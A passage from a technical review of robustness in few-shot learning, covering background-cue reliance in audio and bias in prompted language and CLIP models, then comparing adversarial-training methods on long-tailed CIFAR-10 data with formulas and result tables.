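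A causal-reasoning method designed for this problem changed the accuracy of four learners by about one percentage point or less. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that self-supervised learning, which trains without class labels, is unsuitable here. Their results support this for some of the extra training tasks they added to ProtoNet, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated. But two larger backbones pre-trained entirely without labels reached 70.65% and 71.21% on 5-shot tasks, among the best results in the study.

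Sound allows a more controlled test, because researchers can mix any event with any background. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, combined sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells. In matched tasks, the support and query clips of a class share backgrounds. In shifted tasks, the query backgrounds change and may be ones that accompany other classes. These are the 5-shot accuracies:

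| Encoder | ProtoNet, matched | ProtoNet, shifted | Proto-LP, matched | Proto-LP, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12, trained on the benchmark | 79.34% | 68.89% | 60.84% | 57.69% |
| CLAP | 95.30% | 86.98% | 97.43% | 95.68% |
| AudioMAE | 93.05% | 80.02% | 97.54% | 95.14% |
| AST | 95.88% | 87.42% | 97.64% | 95.08% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.72% | 84.99% | 98.22% | 96.73% |

The last four are large pre-trained audio models with frozen weights. They were much more accurate than the small network, but ProtoNet still lost 8 to 13 points with them when the backgrounds changed. Proto-LP, which classifies all the queries together based on how they cluster, lost less than 3 points. It needs a batch of queries, so it does not suit someone with a single recording to classify.

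Extra examples often made the learners more dependent on the background. With a four-layer network, ProtoNet lost 2.3 points on 1-shot tasks and 10.8 on 5-shot tasks. The 5-shot loss may be larger because averaging five clips cancels their random differences but keeps any background they share.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that a changed background mainly affects the length of a feature vector rather than its direction, so methods that ignore length should be safer. Their results for large models only partly support this. Baseline++, which compares only directions, lost 8.71 points with CLAP, slightly more than ProtoNet's 8.32.

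### Large language and image models

Prompting has the same limitation as a frozen backbone because it changes no weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two workers a pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose that worker when the pronoun was male than when it was female. Across four models, the biases before and after prompting were correlated at 0.94 or higher.

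With Llama 3 8B, the average size of the bias was 27.8% without examples and 20.6% with 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes. Drawing more of these examples from the most biased occupations lowered it to 15.1%. The correlation with the original biases stayed at 0.90 or above for every way of choosing the examples, but it would be 1 even if every bias had halved. The examples therefore weakened the stereotypes considerably but left their pattern across occupations much the same. Stating the opposite stereotypes outright reversed the pattern in some models but not in Falcon 40B, where the correlation was still 0.87.

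Extensive training can reduce the differences between pre-trained models. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) adapted 29 versions of CLIP to answer questions about images and write captions. They found no consistent relationship between a model's social biases before and after adaptation. The adapted models' internal representations had become more alike, whichever version of CLIP they started from. A few-shot method that freezes CLIP's encoders does not have this effect.

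The choice of pre-trained model matters more when its weights will stay fixed. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models and found that the pre-training dataset predicted social bias best, while architecture made little difference. Datasets filtered to improve performance tended to produce more biased models, so a high benchmark score is a poor guide to choosing a less biased model.

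It may also be possible to train models to ignore spurious cues in general. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 misleading patterns from real photographs to test 15 models that answer questions about images, and even the strongest models of the time often failed. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of some patterns improved accuracy on patterns it had not covered, but lowered overall performance.

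## Adversarial training on long-tailed data

When a training set has thousands of images of some classes and only a hundred of others, adversarial training makes the classifier robust mainly on the common classes. Against very small perturbations, accuracy on the rare classes can even be lower than after ordinary training. Correcting the loss for class sizes and varying the training images more widely make up much of the difference. Newer methods raise robustness on rare classes further, but some of them lower it on common ones. Nearly all the experiments train a classifier from scratch and test it on the same classes, so their results apply only indirectly to few-shot tasks.

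### Why the small class loses more

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, analyse a problem with two classes, a head class (y = +1) that is r times as common as a tail class (y = −1). Each example has n independent features with mean ηy and variance 1, and the attacker can move every feature by up to ε, which is less than η. The classifier is linear. The classifier with the lowest clean error and the one with the lowest error under attack both weight all features equally, so they differ only in where they place the boundary. Their errors on attacked tail examples are

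ordinary training: Φ( −√n(η − ε) + ln r / (2√n η) )

adversarial training: Φ( −√n(η − ε) + ln r / (2√n (η − ε)) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. The second error is larger whenever r is above 1, because η − ε is smaller than η.

Take two features, with η = 1, ε = 0.5 and r = 5. The classifier adds up the features, and the sum averages 2 for the head class and −2 for the tail class. Ordinary training puts the boundary at −0.80, while adversarial training puts it at −1.61, much closer to the tail class. An attack raises a typical tail example from −2 to −1, which crosses the second boundary but not the first. The formulas give these errors under attack:

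| Training | Head class | Tail class | All examples | Mean of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.1% | 44.5% | 15.8% | 27.3% |
| Adversarial | 3.3% | 66.7% | 13.8% | 35.0% |

On long-tailed data, adversarial training meets its objective of lowering the total number of errors by misclassifying many tail examples. The attack brings the classes closer together, so the features carry less information about the class and the best guess depends more on which class is common.

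However, the model leaves out the main benefit of adversarial training, which is that it teaches a network to ignore fragile features. All the model's features are equally useful, so none are fragile, and with equal class sizes both kinds of training would produce the same classifier. The theorem therefore shows the harm to the tail class but not the gain that a real network might get from better features.

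Cho and colleagues also tested real networks on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, at several imbalance ratios. Under PGD at 2/255, adversarial training gave higher robust accuracy overall, but ordinary training did better on the tail class. This reversal probably depends on the small budget. At 8/255, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, measured 0.00% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained network on the whole test set, including the tail classes. Adversarial training hardly helped the tail at 8/255 either, leaving 1.0% accuracy on the smallest class in Cho and colleagues' tests at an imbalance ratio of 50.

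### Balanced robustness

A single average can hide such a failure. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, propose balanced robustness, which is the mean of the robust accuracies R of the C classes:

balanced robustness = (1/C) Σ R_c

Suppose a test set has 900 images of one class and 100 of another, and a model under attack classifies 50% of the first class correctly and none of the second. Ordinary robust accuracy is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%, while balanced robustness is 25%.

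Wang and colleagues computed both measures for AT-BSL, a form of adversarial training that corrects the loss for class sizes. These are its scores on CIFAR-10-LT, the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Imbalance ratio | Ordinary robust accuracy | Balanced robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.99% | 25.26% |
| 20 | 36.40% | 21.46% |
| 50 | 44.19% | 19.79% |
| 100 | 45.78% | 18.29% |

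By the ordinary measure, the model seems to improve as its training data become more imbalanced. The test set must have become more imbalanced too, so that the well-protected head classes made up a growing share of it. The per-class scores at an imbalance ratio of 10 are consistent with a test set with 1,000 aeroplanes and 100 trucks.

The other studies discussed here appear to use the standard CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images of every class, so the two measures are equal for them. Balanced robustness is still an average. A score of 25% across two classes could come from 25% on each or from 50% on one and 0% on the other, so scores for the tail classes are needed as well.

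### RoBal, and a gain that disappeared

At a ratio of 50, CIFAR-10-LT has 5,000 training images of aeroplanes, about 1,360 of cats and 100 of trucks. Wu and colleagues combined adversarial training with many existing remedies for long-tailed data on this set, then designed their own method, RoBal. It has four parts:

- **A cosine classifier** scores each class by the angle between its weight vector and the image's features, and ignores their lengths. In an ordinary head, the weight vectors of tail classes tend to be shorter, and successful attacks tend to lengthen the features.
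- **A class-size term** in the training loss is the logit adjustment described earlier, also called balanced softmax.
- **An extra margin**, larger for the head classes, compensates for the looser fit that the class-size term allows them.
- **A stability penalty** comes from TRADES.

These are some of the results with a large convolutional network, WideResNet-34-10, at 8/255:

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
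|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% |
| With the class-size term in the loss | 74.46% | 32.45% | 30.55% |
| With a class-size correction after training | 74.25% | 31.95% | 30.45% |
| With class weights rescaled after training | 73.84% | 39.05% | 28.23% |
| RoBal | 74.51% | 33.87% | 32.04% |

Rescaling the class weights seemed to add almost 10 points of robustness under PGD, but there was practically no gain under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues traced the difference to the size of the class scores. If the scores are very large, the model's confidence is close to 100% and the gradient vanishes. If they are very small, the model rates all classes about equally likely, and PGD pushes the features in nearly the same direction at every step, whatever the image, which makes it little better than a one-step attack.

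RoBal's own gain is more reliable. It also held at other imbalance ratios, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 25.97% to 28.97% at a ratio of 100 and from 35.51% to 38.90% at a ratio of 10. But more than half of the improvement at a ratio of 50 came with the class-size term alone, and a simple correction after training worked almost as well.

Before any rebalancing, the head classes were more robust than the same classes in a network trained on the full, balanced dataset. Similarly, in the two-class model, the head class's error under attack falls from 24.0% with equal class sizes to 3.3% when it is five times as common. Some of the head classes' robustness therefore comes only from the network's tendency to guess them, and any method that removes this tendency will lower their scores.

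### Balanced softmax and more varied images

Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, took RoBal apart on a smaller network, ResNet-18. They kept RoBal's training settings and the ratio of 50, and added its parts one at a time:

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 54.91% | 28.05% | 26.75% | 21 |
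| With balanced softmax (AT-BSL) | 70.21% | 31.91% | 29.48% | 21 |
| AT-BSL with a cosine classifier | 71.99% | 34.73% | 28.43% | 22 |
| Full RoBal | 70.34% | 35.93% | 29.54% | 39 |

Balanced softmax alone matched the full method under AutoAttack in about half the time. The cosine classifier raised the PGD score but lowered the AutoAttack score, which is another sign that it partly masks the gradient.

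Yue and colleagues then found that AT-BSL shows robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines as training continues. RoBal had shown no such decline because its published code cut the learning rate to almost nothing late in training, so the model stopped changing. With improved settings, AT-BSL's accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 31.78% and ended at 26.97%. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotation or altered contrast to each image, raised these figures to 34.24% and 33.44%.

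Earlier work on balanced data found that such augmentation limits overfitting without improving the best score. Yue and colleagues attribute the extra benefit on long-tailed data to the variety of augmentations. Only one of RandAugment's 14 operations, the contrast change, helped when used alone. Three others were harmful alone, but adding them to the remaining 11 raised robust accuracy from 32.12% to 34.24%. A small class, with 100 images for example, probably benefits most from this variety, and the improvements were larger in the five smallest classes.

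On WideResNet-34-10, AT-BSL with a related form of augmentation scored 37.15% under AutoAttack, 6.66 points higher than RoBal's 30.49%. The difference came from better training settings and augmentation, not from balanced softmax. Under RoBal's settings, AT-BSL scored 30.21%, slightly less than RoBal. Better settings added 2.6 points, and augmentation added another 4.35.

Class size also does not fully explain the differences in robustness between classes. Cats remained the least robust class, although they had over 13 times as many training images as trucks.

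### Learning from a balanced teacher

Cho and colleagues add a second network that has seen the classes equally often. Their method has two stages:

1. Build a balanced training set by repeating images of small classes and dropping images of large ones. At a ratio of 50, every class gets 2,500 images, so each truck appears 25 times and half of the aeroplanes are left out. Train a "teacher" on this set with PGD for 30 epochs.
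2. Train the final model on the full long-tailed set with balanced softmax, and add a penalty when its prediction for a perturbed image differs from the teacher's prediction for the clean one.

The researchers call this self-distillation, because both networks have the same architecture. On CIFAR-100-LT, the teacher's overall robustness was lower than that of AT-BSL, but it did better on the tail, with 14.1% compared with 12.4%. These are the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50 and a budget of 8/255. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under PGD:

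| Method | All classes, AutoAttack, best | Trucks, PGD, best | All classes, AutoAttack, last | Trucks, PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 27.57% | 1.0% | 25.81% | 2.2% |
| RoBal | 28.83% | 33.1% | 25.00% | 15.9% |
| AT-BSL | 32.27% | 22.0% | 27.46% | 8.7% |
| Self-distillation | 34.32% | 36.9% | 33.74% | 36.2% |

The 20.3-point gain in tail robustness reported in the abstract is self-distillation's lead over RoBal at their last checkpoints. At their best checkpoints, the lead is 3.8 points. Most of the reported gain therefore comes from preventing a decline in robustness late in training, which stopping earlier would also have limited. RoBal's 33.1% may also be too high, since its overall score falls from 35.33% under PGD to 28.83% under AutoAttack.

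Augmentation gives much of the same benefit as self-distillation. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10, AT-BSL with RandAugment reached 16.8% accuracy on the ten smallest classes under PGD, compared with 17.9% for self-distillation without RandAugment. Over all classes, their AutoAttack scores were 18.58% and 18.73%. Adding a learned set of augmentations to self-distillation raised its AutoAttack score to 20.08%, so the two methods are partly complementary.

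Neither method helps much when a class has very few training images. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the ten smallest classes of CIFAR-100-LT have about 10 to 14 images each. Robust accuracy on these classes was 5.2% with self-distillation and 4.2% with AT-BSL, compared with 1% for random guessing.

### TAET: finding weak classes by their loss

A correction based on class size cannot help cats, which are numerous but hard to protect. TAET, the method of Wang and colleagues, looks at the average loss L_c of each class instead. It trains on clean images for 40 epochs, then switches to PGD-perturbed images for 60 epochs and minimises

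α · (1/C) Σ L_c + β · (1/C) Σ (L_c − L̄)² + γ · Σ (L_c / Σⱼ Lⱼ)²

where L̄ is the mean of the class losses. The first term counts all classes equally, the second penalises differences between them, and the third grows when a few classes account for most of the loss.

On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 10, balanced robustness under AutoAttack was 30.57%, compared with 25.26% for AT-BSL. The gain extended to most tail classes. Under PGD, accuracy rose from 19% to 27% on trucks, from 21.7% to 36.3% on ships and from 21.7% to 32.5% on horses, but only from 23.0% to 23.7% on dogs. Clean accuracy on the uneven test set fell from 77.74% to 76.31%, while mean clean accuracy across classes rose from 72.74% to 74.67%, so the head classes must have lost some clean accuracy.

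On DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images with seven classes and an imbalance ratio of about 59, TAET was hardly better than AT-BSL, with 21.74% balanced robustness compared with 21.04%.

The baseline on CIFAR-10-LT may also have been weak. At a ratio of 50, Wang and colleagues measured 19.79% balanced robustness for AT-BSL at the end of training. Yue and colleagues had reported 26.97% for the same method, network, ratio and stage of training, which is higher than TAET's 25.30%.

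A later comparison makes TAET look less important. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reran three methods with WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100. On the eight smallest classes, accuracy under PGD was 18.45% for RoBal, 20.28% for TAET and 26.39% for AT-BSL with augmentation. TAET did not have the same augmentation, so the gap between it and AT-BSL is better evidence of the value of varied images than of a difference between the two losses.

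### Larger perturbations for smaller classes

Zhang and colleagues' own method, RobustLT, changes the attack used in training. If n_max is the size of the largest class, a class y with n_y images has the ratio K_y = n_max / n_y and gets the perturbation budget

ε_y = (1 − α) ε + α ε · √(ln K_y) / Σⱼ pⱼ √(ln Kⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of training images in class j. The average budget over all training images stays at ε. With ε = 8/255, a ratio of 50 and α = 0.3, the formula gives about 5.6/255 for aeroplanes, 8.0/255 for automobiles and 12.9/255 for trucks. In tests, the attacker has 8/255 for every class.

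Stronger attacks on trucks during training push the boundary away from them, which counteracts the shift that the larger classes cause. Zhang and colleagues proved for a two-class model that suitable budgets can put the boundary back in the middle, provided the classes are not too uneven. In the two-feature example above, with r = 2, budgets of 0.1 for the head and 0.66 for the tail would center the boundary. With r = 5, no pair of budgets works, because the head class outweighs the tail even if training leaves the head images unperturbed. They also note that the square root of the logarithm depends on their simplified assumptions, so it is best treated as a reasonable rule of thumb.

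RobustLT also raises all budgets gradually from zero. In most of the CIFAR-10-LT tests, this increase takes 80% of training. The schedule resembles the one that helped when fine-tuning ordinary backbones.

The method can be added to others. Zhang and colleagues report averages for all ten classes and for the eight smallest, from which one can work out the average for the two largest. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT under PGD at 8/255, and AT-BSL includes augmentation:

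| Base method and ratio | Two largest classes, before | After | Eight smallest classes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-BSL, 10 | 72.7% | 66.6% | 39.9% | 44.4% |
| AT-BSL, 50 | 75.5% | 66.6% | 28.6% | 36.0% |
| AT-BSL, 100 | 69.1% | 67.1% | 26.4% | 32.3% |
| RoBal, 10 | 78.0% | 64.6% | 30.3% | 36.8% |
| RoBal, 100 | 71.3% | 65.4% | 18.5% | 26.9% |
| TAET, 10 | 61.7% | 53.6% | 37.6% | 39.8% |
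| TAET, 100 | 57.8% | 55.0% | 20.3% | 24.5% |

RobustLT improved results for the tail classes and worsened them for the head classes in every row. With AT-BSL at a ratio of 50, the head lost almost 9 points and the tail gained more than 7. There are four times as many tail classes as head classes, so the overall average rose from 37.98% to 42.11%. Under AutoAttack, the gain was smaller, from 34.57% to 37.49%. Someone who cares mainly about total errors on data as uneven as the training set might still prefer the model without RobustLT.

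Changing the perturbation sizes does not replace the other remedies. At a ratio of 100, adding RobustLT to plain adversarial training raised tail accuracy only from 10.87% to 13.73%, about half of what AT-BSL with augmentation achieved without RobustLT. The benefit also depended on the network. With ResNet-18 at a ratio of 50, tail accuracy rose only from 31.50% to 32.49%.

### What may not carry over to few-shot tasks

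A few-shot learner faces new classes, often with less data than the smallest class in these experiments. Small support classes should still be easier to attack, because their prototypes are noisier. In the earlier model of ProtoNet's bias, with one finch and nine catamarans, a query's squared distance to the wrong prototype exceeds its squared distance to the right one by an average of D² − 0.89dσ² for a finch and D² + 0.89dσ² for a catamaran. If D² is 1.5dσ², the finch's gap is about a quarter of the catamaran's, so an attacker would have to move the finch's features only about a quarter as far along the line between the prototypes.

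ProtoNet does not minimise a loss when it learns a new task, so balanced softmax does not apply at that stage. MAML could use balanced softmax in its inner loop, but adjusting for class size cannot make up for having only one example of a class.

If the meta-training set is long-tailed, some remedies may transfer to new classes better than others. Wu and colleagues gained nearly as much from correcting for class size after training as from doing so during training, which suggests that the correction mainly improves the classifier head. A few-shot learner discards that head. Augmentation and class-specific perturbation budgets change the images the backbone learns from, so they seem more likely to help with new classes, but these experiments do not test that.

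The closest evidence on adversarial fine-tuning is a small test by Zhang and colleagues with DeiT-S, a pre-trained vision transformer. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, RobustLT raised AT-BSL's robust accuracy from 33.46% to 34.21% overall and from 27.95% to 28.66% on the eight smallest classes. On 20 ImageNet classes at the same ratio, it raised overall robust accuracy from 16.30% to 18.73%, but tail accuracy rose only from 17.25% to 17.50%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. The smallest CIFAR-10-LT class had 100 training images, 20 times as many as a class in a 5-shot task.
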